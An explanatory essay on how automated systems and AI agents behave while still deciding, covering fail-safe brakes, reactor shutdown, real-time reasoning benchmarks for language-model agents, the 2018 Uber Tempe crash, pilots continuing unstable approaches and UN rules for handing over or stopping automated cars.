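# What an AI system should do while it is still deciding

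## Why a system that is still deciding is already acting

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, detects an obstacle 35 metres ahead and takes two seconds to decide what to do. The car travels about 28 metres in that time. If it had braked at once, a moderate deceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared would have stopped it before the obstacle. Stopping in the remaining 7 metres requires more than 13 metres per second squared, which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. The system may reach the right decision and still hit the obstacle, because the car kept moving while the system was deciding.

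Any AI system has the same problem if its surroundings change while it thinks, waits for an answer or negotiates. Engineers faced this problem long before AI, when they designed trains and reactors that had to respond sensibly if the driver collapsed or the power failed.

### Basic terms

Deliberation is the time and computation between noticing that a decision is needed and committing to an action. Latency is the delay between asking a system or a person for a decision and receiving it, including time spent crossing a network or waiting for a human supervisor to respond. Time pressure is how fast the situation changes compared with how fast the agent can decide. Two seconds of deliberation is far too long for the car above but hardly matters for a program that sorts email.

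A default action is what a system does when no new decision has arrived, whether someone chose it or it follows from the design. A null action is issuing no command, which lets whatever is already happening continue. The two can differ. Some trains, for example, brake by default when the driver issues no command. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unreasonable risk. How long the system stays there matters, because a state that is harmless for a minute can be dangerous after an hour.

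### Every system has a default

Some designers deliberately choose a default for what the system does while it is deciding. If designers never consider the matter, the system still does something, usually whatever the hardware or control program happens to produce. Three common defaults are repeating the last command, doing nothing, and stopping.

Software for testing AI agents often pauses the simulated world until the agent has finished thinking, so a delay has no consequences. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games without this pause. Each game gives the agent a fixed allowance of thinking per step and applies a default action if the agent hasn't chosen one by the time the allowance runs out. In *Freeway*, where the agent crosses lanes of traffic, and in *Snake*, where it steers a growing snake towards food, the default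 is to keep moving in the same direction. In *Overcooked*, where the agent prepares dishes with a partner, the default is to stand idle. These defaults are reasonable for their games, but the snake can still run into a wall and the idle cook can hold up the kitchen.

The effect of a null action depends on what is already under way. A moving car that receives no new steering or braking command keeps rolling, which is harmless on an empty straight road but takes it off the road at the next bend. If a hovering drone's route-planning software stops issuing commands but its flight controller keeps running, the drone holds its position until the battery runs low. If the motors receive no commands, it falls. A half-finished file transfer usually stays as it is, and the program can resume or delete it later, though there are exceptions, such as a transfer that was overwriting the only good copy.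 "Do nothing" is therefore an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which commands will stop and what the machine does without them.

### Machines that stop when the command disappears

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault or a missing command leads it to a safe state, usually a stop. An early and influential example comes from railways. George Westinghouse patented a compressed-air brake in 1869. In the simplest form of air brake, the driver opens a valve and air flows down a pipe to press the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the train loses its brakes, possibly without anyone noticing until they try to stop.

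According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Westinghouse reversed the arrangement a few years later. He gave every vehicle its own air reservoir and control valve and kept the whole brake line under pressure, which held the brakes off. When the pressure dropped, whether because the driver released air or because the train had separated, the valve on each vehicle sent stored air to the brakes and the train stopped.

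The dead man's handle extends this logic to the driver, who has to keep pressing a handle or pedal. If the driver stops pressing, the device cuts the power and applies the brakes. Interest in such controls grew with electric trams and urban railways, where drivers began to work alone. Steam locomotives had carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train if the driver fell ill.

A crash near Waterfall, south of Sydney, in January 2003 exposed a weakness in the foot pedal meant to stop a train if its driver is incapacitated. The driver of a passenger train very probably became incapacitated just after leaving the station, according to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, and the train kept accelerating at full power. It overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit, killing the driver and six passengers. According to Research Data Australia's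 summary, a later commission of inquiry concluded that the dead weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal down. Investigators found that the pedal took at least 84 newtons of force to set, but on the trains they measured it stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. In simulator tests, a person weighing more than 110 kg could hold it down involuntarily by resting both feet on it. The mechanism was designed to brake when the driver's command stopped, but the weight of the driver's legs registered as a continuing command.

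A vigilance control addresses part of this problem by requiring the driver to do something at intervals. If the driver does not respond, it shows a warning light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes. A study for the commission found that such a control would have slowed the Waterfall train in time. But even a safety device that does no thinking can act too late. The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators declined to treat the vigilance control as a complete substitute for a dead man's device, because on some stretches of track a train could reach overturning speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle.

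At the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the physicist Norman Hilberry stood on a balcony with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop a rod into the core if the other safety rods failed. That backup depended on a person acting. *Control Element Drive Mechanisms* (2008), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, describes one later US design in which electromagnetic coils hold up the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so halt the chain reaction when they enter the core. A shutdown signal opens circuit breakers, the coils lose power and the rods drop. A lasting power failure also makes the rods drop, without a signal from anyone. A flywheel on the generator that feeds the coils keeps it running through very brief interruptions, so a flicker in the supply need not shut down the plant.

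US law makes the principle a requirement for nuclear reactors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor's protection system must "fail into a safe state", or into another state that its designers have shown to be acceptable, if it is disconnected or loses energy. When automatic isolation valves on certain pipes leaving the reactor containment lose power, they must take whichever position is safer, so someone has to establish that position in advance.

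All these devices go to a safe state when they lose the command. They don't have to diagnose the fault, and the means of stopping are already in place, as compressed air in a reservoir or the weight of a suspended rod. They don't have to deliberate in an emergency because an engineer decided years earlier what they would do. The engineer had to assume that a safe state exists and that the machine can reach it quickly.

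### When a stop is not enough

A parked train in Quebec showed how the first assumption can fail. In July 2013 an engineer left a train of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the engineer had set some hand brakes, released the automatic brake along the train and left the locomotives' independent brake on, with one engine idling to maintain the air supply. The independent brake needs air pressure to grip. A fire broke out on the locomotive that night, and firefighters put it out and shut off the engine. The air leaked away, and about 59 minutes later the train began to move. It ran about seven miles downhill and derailed in the town centre at 65 mph, killing 47 people, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014). The parked train had never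 been fully safe, because it depended on a running engine to stay still.

Similarly, dropping the control rods into a nuclear reactor ends the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 per cent of the reactor's previous power after a long steady run. Without cooling, that is enough to damage the core. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires a heat removal system with enough duplication to work after any single failure, on either onsite or offsite electricity alone.

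Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps performing its function, perhaps in reduced form, after a fault. An airliner needs this property because it can't stop in midair, which is partly why it has more than one engine. The same machine can have some parts designed to stop after a fault and others designed to keep working. A nuclear reactor's control rods stop the reaction when they lose power, but its cooling has to continue, so turning everything off would be unsafe.

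### How longer reasoning becomes longer delay

A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. It produces a decision as text, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model processes the input, computes which tokens are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In ordinary generation each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot write the end of its reasoning before the middle. Wen and colleagues express the resulting delay as

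T = N × TPOT

where T is the time spent generating, N is the number of tokens and TPOT is the time per output token. The model also needs time to read its input, but for long outputs that part becomes negligible.

At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, a 100-token answer takes two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers the same 28 metres as before. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs another 20 seconds, and the car covers a further 278 metres. Faster hardware or a smaller model reduces the time per token, but longer outputs still take longer. Many recent models learn in training to write out extended reasoning before they answer, because this improves their answers on hard problems.

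Delay hurt agents in the games of Wen and colleagues, who set the time pressure by limiting how many tokens an agent could write before the game advanced. When they cut the allowance from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the average score of an agent that finished its plan before acting fell from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. When they truncated a reasoning model's output to fit the time available, it usually produced no valid action and scored 0.01, against 0.39 for a model that answered without extended reasoning. The experiments used DeepSeek models from 2025, and newer ones may manage their time better. But if a model states its decision only at the end of its reasoning and is stopped halfway, there is no decision to carry out, and the default action takes effect.

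Running the model on a distant server adds a further delay that varies with network conditions. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, point out that much work on language models in robotics assumes the timing of a robot's actions is not critical. That assumption suits a robot arm sorting objects on a table, but while a fast-moving drone waits for a reply, it can pass the point where a crash is avoidable. The paper's system checks for unusual conditions 20 times a second on an onboard computer. Each check is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies about 18 seconds per GPT-4 reply. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the exact number matters less than its causes, long outputs and a remote connection, which also slow newer models.

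Sinha and colleagues compare their approach to how human drivers react when startled. Drivers often lift off the throttle before they have worked out what they are looking at. This slows the car while they are still deciding how to deal with the obstacle, and gives them more time to think.

### Four answers and three disputes

Proposals for what an AI system should do while it is still deciding fall into four groups. The first is to hand control to a person or stop. For an automated vehicle, stopping means reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The second is to keep operating, perhaps more slowly or with fewer functions, because an abrupt stop can create its own hazard. The third is to always have a proven fallback plan ready and follow it if no better decision arrives. This keeps the system out of an inevitable collision state, from which every available action leads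 to a crash. The fourth is to keep thinking until further thinking is likely to lose more than it gains, and then act.

The choice among these approaches depends largely on three disputed questions. The first is whether stopping is safe, especially for a vehicle in live traffic. The second is whether an agent can tell how much time it has, which matters most to methods that budget thinking time. The third is what agents sharing a road or a task should do before they have agreed, since one agent's default may be safe only if the others choose a compatible one.

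## How undecided systems stay on a dangerous course

If a system needs longer to decide than its surroundings allow, it usually continues what it was doing. Its last command may remain in force. It may reach a decision that suits a situation that has already passed. Its designers may have made it wait while it checks whether a hazard is real. Even an agent with enough time to change course may detect the warning signs and continue anyway.

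### The last command remains in force

Wen and colleagues call their three unpaused games Real-Time Reasoning Gym. They time the games in tokens instead of seconds so that hardware speed does not affect the results. On DeepSeek's own service, their agents took about 0.047 seconds per token. At that speed, the harshest setting of 4,000 tokens per step gives an agent a little over three minutes for each move, which is longer than anyone crossing a real road has before the traffic moves again.

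The researchers compared three designs. A reactive agent makes a move at every step, using a model that answers without extended reasoning. A planning agent uses a reasoning model to work out a sequence of moves, taking as many steps as it needs, and then carries the sequence out. The default action applies until the plan is ready. AgileThinker, the researchers' own design, runs a fast model and a reasoning model side by side.

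The table gives scores averaged over the three games, where 1 is the best possible. The games are of medium difficulty in the two columns that vary the time, and each step allows 8,000 tokens in the two that vary the difficulty.

| Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 4,000 tokens per step | Easy games | Hard games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Planning | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
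| AgileThinker | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The planning agent does badly under time pressure because it spends most of the game on the default action. With 4,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.02 in both *Snake* and *Overcooked*, but the default actions led to different failures. The snake kept moving in the same direction and usually died before eating anything, while the cook stood idle and finished almost no dishes. Outside a game, most people would much rather have a machine that stands idle than one that crashes.

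The reactive agent never misses its turn, so extra time pressure doesn't hurt it. But it can't look far ahead, and its score falls sharply as the games get harder.

AgileThinker's reasoning model works without interruption, often across several game steps. Towards the end of each step, the fast model reads the current position and whatever the reasoning model has written so far, then picks one move. The fast model is told that the reasoning may be out of date and that it should treat the plan as a reference, not an order. This lets the agent use part of a plan before it is complete. The fast model needs enough time to do this. Out of 8,000 tokens per step, it did best with about 5,000 in *Freeway* and about 2,000 in the other two games. It did badly with 500.

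AgileThinker runs two models, which takes more computing power than running one and brings no benefit when time is plentiful. At 32,000 tokens per step in *Snake*, the planning agent alone scored 0.96, while AgileThinker scored 0.83. AgileThinker also needs access to the planning model's raw reasoning, which several companies hide. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers could pass only the finished plan to the fast model. This still raised the score in *Freeway* at the shortest time limit from 0.05 for planning alone to 0.26.

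Newer models have the same problem. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on six types of game in which the last accepted control stays active until a new one arrives. If Mario is running towards an enemy, he keeps running while the model considers a jump. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that scores a fixed list of options and answers in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model they tested averaged more than 16.62, so answering quickly was not enough to play well.

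### The decision suits an earlier moment

A late decision can be worse than none if the agent acts on it as though nothing had changed. In one *Snake* game that Wen and colleagues describe, the planning agent began reasoning from the position at step 1. At step 3 it was still reasoning, and the default action was moving the snake to the left. The agent reasoned well, working out that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision later and that the food would last long enough for the snake to delay eating it. But the plan started from a square that the snake had already left, so when the agent carried it out, the snake hit a wall.

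In the same position at step 3, the reactive agent used the current board but went for the nearest food, and three steps later it could not avoid a collision. AgileThinker used both the current board and the warning about the trap, and moved up towards safer food.

The gap between observation and action can be much shorter than this and still matter. Pan and colleagues distinguish a model's response latency from what they call action age, the time between observing the game and applying the action:

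L = tᵣ − tₒ and A = tₐ − tₒ

Here tₒ is the moment of observation, tᵣ the moment the response arrives and tₐ the moment the action takes effect. The action age A can exceed the latency L because a response may not take effect until the game's next update. In one *Snake* game, a left turn was safe when the model observed the board. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the game updated every 667 milliseconds, so the snake moved down one square before the turn took effect, and turning left from there was fatal.

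A language-model agent that reasons through five updates of a game without acting can miss all of them. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call this the stale state problem. They attribute it to a habit that agents carry over from environments that pause until the agent acts and only then give it a new observation. To remedy this, they add each new state to the model's input as it occurs, even in the middle of its reasoning.

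They tested this on a small model that had already trained under time pressure. When *Snake* advanced every 200 tokens, the extra observations raised the model's score from 0.56 to 0.94 on the kinds of task it had trained on. When the game advanced every 50 tokens, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. Fresh information seems to help mainly when the model has enough time left to use it.

### The system holds back while it checks

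On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

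Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. It expected a car or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an object of unknown type as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

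| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
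| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible; software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; software sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually |
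| 0.02 | No change | Operator turns the wheel |

A woman was walking across the road. The car's sensors detected something ahead for more than four seconds, but nearly every prediction placed it outside the car's path. Her past positions would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software kept deleting them. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, and that plan was out of date 0.3 seconds later because she was still walking.

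The software then applied a rule that Uber called action suppression, which covered any emergency that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. For one second, or until the operator took over, the software withheld braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start of this delay. If the hazard was still there afterwards and the maximum permitted braking could prevent a collision, the car braked at that maximum. If maximum braking could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

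The car did lose some speed in the final second and a half, but that was because its planned route turned right at the next junction.

Uber introduced the rule because its developmental software sometimes detected emergencies that weren't there, and a car that brakes violently for nothing can injure its occupants or get hit from behind. Waiting a second gives a false detection time to disappear, but if the hazard is real, a car at 70 km/h travels more than 19 metres in that time. The rule applied only to emergencies that already called for hard braking, when there was little time to spare. The same delay might have been acceptable for hazards that the software detected early. The software also didn't ease off during that second, whereas the startled drivers described by Sinha and colleagues would ease off first and work out the details afterwards.

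A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software identified the emergency, and that it needed nearly 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate immediately would still have reduced the speed at impact from about 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would have hit her at roughly 50 km/h or more even without the one-second wait.

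The car lost more time earlier, while the software was repeatedly reclassifying her. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and did not hit her. Uber ran this test itself and already knew how the crash had happened, but the result fits the data from the car.

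The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about one second before the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, among other factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible interference between the two radar systems. The software's one-second wait therefore relied on the operator to act.

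The investigators accepted that briefly withholding a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development. They criticised Uber for combining the wait with a policy of not braking when braking could only soften the collision. Uber later shortened the wait in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), down from a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h), so its result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the speed of the crash.

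### Pilots who continue an unstable approach

Before landing, an airliner should be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and landing gear set. Airlines set a height, often about 1,000 feet above the ground, by which the crew must have done this. If they haven't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

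Crews rarely go around when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that only about 3 per cent of those ended in a go-around. In 10,000 approaches, that is 350 to 400 unstable ones and about 10 to 12 go-arounds.

To find out why, the project's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. Many had both flown a go-around and continued an unstable approach to landing within the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe either their most recent go-around or their most recent continued approach. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the instability had seemed, pilots recalling a go-around averaged 4.20 and those recalling a continued approach averaged 2.36. The two groups reported similar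 levels of fatigue and similarly little pressure from their companies to land. Among those who had continued, only 46 per cent said they had discussed going around.

Some of the difference in perceived risk was probably justified. The pilots who had gone around were more likely to report a deviation from the flight path (70 per cent against 49) and poor visual reference to the ground (19 per cent against 10). The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, and hindsight may have affected the answers. Even so, the pilots who had landed tended to agree that they should not have made the decision they did, with an average of 4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who had gone around.

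Continuing to land is sometimes safer than breaking off the approach and going around. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, and the risk of losing control is higher during a go-around than in other phases of flight. But crews could go around more often when the rules require it. A couple of airlines told the project that theirs did so nearly every time.

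Britain's Civil Aviation Authority reported in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that continued unstable approaches were increasing. It calculated that such an approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike. Most still end uneventfully, and the authority warned that crews and airlines can mistake this for evidence that the margin was adequate. It responded by making the go-around the expected outcome. A captain may still continue, but should be able to name a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous in that case.

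Cognitive lockup is psychologists' term for the wider tendency to finish a task when a more urgent one has appeared. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) reviews several possible causes, including reluctance to waste effort already spent and the mental work of switching tasks. In one experiment it describes, volunteers fought simulated fires, and an urgent fire sometimes broke out during an ordinary one. They were more likely to finish the ordinary fire first if they had nearly put it out, but they got better at switching with practice. Singh gives conflicting accounts of whether time pressure made the problem worse.

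Machines can behave similarly without these causes. The planning agent in *Snake* kept to an outdated plan because its program had no step that compared the plan with the current board, not out of reluctance to waste earlier effort. A pilot on an unstable approach, by contrast, usually has the evidence on the instruments but judges the situation manageable.

Language-model agents come somewhat closer to the human case, because their earlier reasoning can remain in their input and influence later actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models on tasks in which the right action depended on a changing set of locks. When a later event made an earlier note wrong, an agent responded little to the event if it acted without new reasoning, but its actions followed the event if it reasoned again at the moment of action. The researchers also gave agents reasoning written for a history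 in which one lock was in a different state, and the agents acted on that reasoning even though their own history contradicted it.

In both cases, an old judgement can keep directing behaviour after the evidence has changed, and a fresh check can correct it. But these results do not show that language models continue because they are close to finishing or have already invested effort. Reasoning again before every action also takes a machine time, during which its last command stays in force.

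### Failures of design and failures of judgement

In some of these cases the system continued because no decision had arrived and nobody had chosen a suitable default, which is a failure of design. In others the agent had time to decide and chose to continue, so the fault lay in its judgement.

A useful way to test whether delay contributed to a failure is to pause the world and give the agent unlimited time to decide. GPT-6.1-sol scored higher in all six types of game when they paused, so at least some of its failures came from the way the live games handled its delay. A captain who regards an unstable approach as manageable might well reach the same conclusion with another ten minutes to think. The reactive agent in *Snake* is harder to classify, because it chose its own fatal move but its designers had given it a model that could not look far ahead.

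The Tempe crash involved two design failures. First, Uber's engineers deliberately withheld braking for a second and misjudged the risk of relying on the operator during that time. Second, nothing in the NTSB report indicates that anyone decided what the car should do when its software could not settle on what an object was. The car kept driving at nearly full speed because, each time the software reclassified the object, it predicted that the lane ahead was clear. A rule to slow down whenever an object near the road keeps changing type would have covered that case, though it would also have caused some unnecessary slowing.

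Most of the pilots had already decided to land, so a better default for undecided crews would not have helped them. Airlines therefore set the conditions for a go-around before the flight, so that a crew's confidence during the approach is not enough reason to continue.

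## The case for handing over or stopping

The oldest approach to indecision is to ask a person and, if nobody replies, stop. The main argument for it is that it doesn't rely on the judgement in doubt. A system that can't tell whether the object ahead is a bicycle or a car may be no better at working out which way to swerve, since it would use the same sensors and predictions. Braking in the current lane requires much less judgement.

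The rule also covers emergencies that nobody foresaw. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off a journey, including flash ice, a failed sensor, a lost radio connection and a passenger violently interfering with the driving. One of its three categories covers events that the designers had not considered or had thought too unlikely to plan for. Engineers can't write a specific response to an event they haven't imagined, but a car can stop without identifying what went wrong.

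Stopping is easy to test. An examiner can cover a sensor or leave a request unanswered, then time how long the car takes to stop. It is much harder to test whether a system would choose well in every situation where it might be unsure. Passengers, other drivers and emergency crews can also learn what to expect from a car that always does the same thing.

Slowing down usually reduces the harm even if the system has misunderstood the situation. A car at 30 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h, and it covers half the distance while someone is deciding.

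The doctrine works only if something triggers the request. The Uber car in Tempe repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian in its path, but those changes didn't trigger it to slow down. The more dependable triggers, such as a failed self-test, an empty driver's seat or an expired timer, therefore require little understanding from the system.

### Who has to act

SAE J3016, a set of definitions from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving, and the levels differ mainly in who provides the fallback. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition on its own if it can't continue. The same is true at Level 5, where the ADS isn't limited to particular roads or weather.

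A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out a circularity in these definitions. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the extent of the system's failure. If that condition is the best state a damaged ADS can still reach, then every ADS that stops has reached it. A Level 3 car that halts in a busy lane when its driver doesn't respond would then qualify as Level 4.

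The commentary proposes two terms to fix this. The attainable condition is the best that the ADS can achieve with whatever still works. The expected condition is the best that a working ADS could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no driver could get the car to the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may have to stop in its lane because it can't detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A working ADS would have reached the shoulder, so the stop counts as a failure, though perhaps an excusable one.

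German law puts more weight on stopping than on asking for help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that an autonomous vehicle must be able to put itself into a state that minimises risk when it reaches a system limit, has a malfunction that impairs its driving, or reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for. The paper concludes that at that edge the vehicle would probably have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre rather than continue with help from a remote operator.

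### Ten seconds to respond, then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed version of "ask, then stop". It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Drivers may use them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When the system needs the driver to resume driving, it issues a request called a transition demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

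The table shows the sequence for an unresponsive driver in a car travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and turns off entertainment on the built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent, including vibration or another warning the driver can feel |
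| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and begins the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| About 19 seconds at the earliest, with ordinary braking | Comes to a standstill and does not move off again without manual input |

The last figure follows from the braking limit. During the manoeuvre, the system must aim to slow the car at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except very briefly or after a severe failure. If the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre starts, the distance it covers after the request is

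d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the waiting time and a the deceleration. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking, or 524 metres in all. At 60 km/h, the total is about 201 metres. Harder braking would shorten the stop but give the driver behind less time to react.

While it waits, the car must keep performing the whole driving task, and it must still brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. It may slow down, and after a severe failure it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

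The regulation also guards against false signs of an alert driver, such as the weight on the pedal in the Waterfall crash. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless, in the past 30 seconds, it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the system must confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road, before it hands over control.

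### How long people need to take over

In driving-simulator studies, most people regain control in less than ten seconds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of a little under three seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road, and they responded faster in urgent situations.

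A car has to wait long enough for slow drivers to take over, so the average response time is a poor guide. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening. Half the responses came within about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been watching the road, and within about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. Some of those drivers would have missed the ten-second mark, though the insistent warnings in a real car might have hurried them.

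Missing the deadline to take over would not necessarily be dangerous, because the car would begin to stop and the driver could still take over while it slowed. The UN's drafters could therefore choose a waiting time that suits most people without accommodating the slowest. Without the stop, they would have had to choose between a much longer wait and a car that nobody was driving.

A greater concern is that drivers can take the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation ended. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Hurrying drivers doesn't solve this. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven reacted sooner but generally drove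 worse.

Ten seconds is thus enough for most people to start driving again, but it may not be enough for them to deal with whatever the automation couldn't handle. Checking that the driver is looking at the road doesn't show that they understand what is happening on it. This is a reason for the car to ask the driver to take over early, while the road ahead is still easy, and to stop if the problem is already close.

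Handing over to someone in a control room is harder still. According to Kröger and Brettin, after a car has stopped, a remote operator has to understand the scene inside and outside it, find out whether the original problem has gone, and check the car's proposed next move or suggest another. The operator may be responsible for several vehicles and may have had nothing to do for hours. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, at least until operators gain experience. The operator also depends on a radio link, and losing that link is one of the reasons for stopping, so a car needs to be able to stop without remote help.

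### What counts as a stop

ISO 23793-1:2024, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, covers two simple kinds. In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay within the lane. The straight stop is easier for a damaged car but is suitable only where the road ahead is fairly straight. A second part of the standard, which Kröger and Brettin describe as still a draft, covers stopping on the shoulder, which requires the car to find a safe gap and change lanes.

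UN Regulation 157 originally limited automated lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. It must then choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, which may still be its own lane.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries with different approval systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among the rules' supporters.

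The new rules separate systems that rely on a fallback user, a person who must resume driving on request, from systems that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that relies on a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. Regulation 157 has the same sequence of request, check and stop.

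"Mitigated" replaces the older word "minimal". In 2020, the drafters preferred "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), a summary of a UN working group's progress. A table in the draft global regulation still referred to a minimal risk manoeuvre until May 2026, when an amendment replaced it with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

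The summary of that amendment gives no reason for the new term, but "mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal", which can suggest that hardly any risk remains. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. Kröger and Brettin likewise point out that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at the time, which is not necessarily a safe one. Some robotaxis, for example, have stopped in live traffic.

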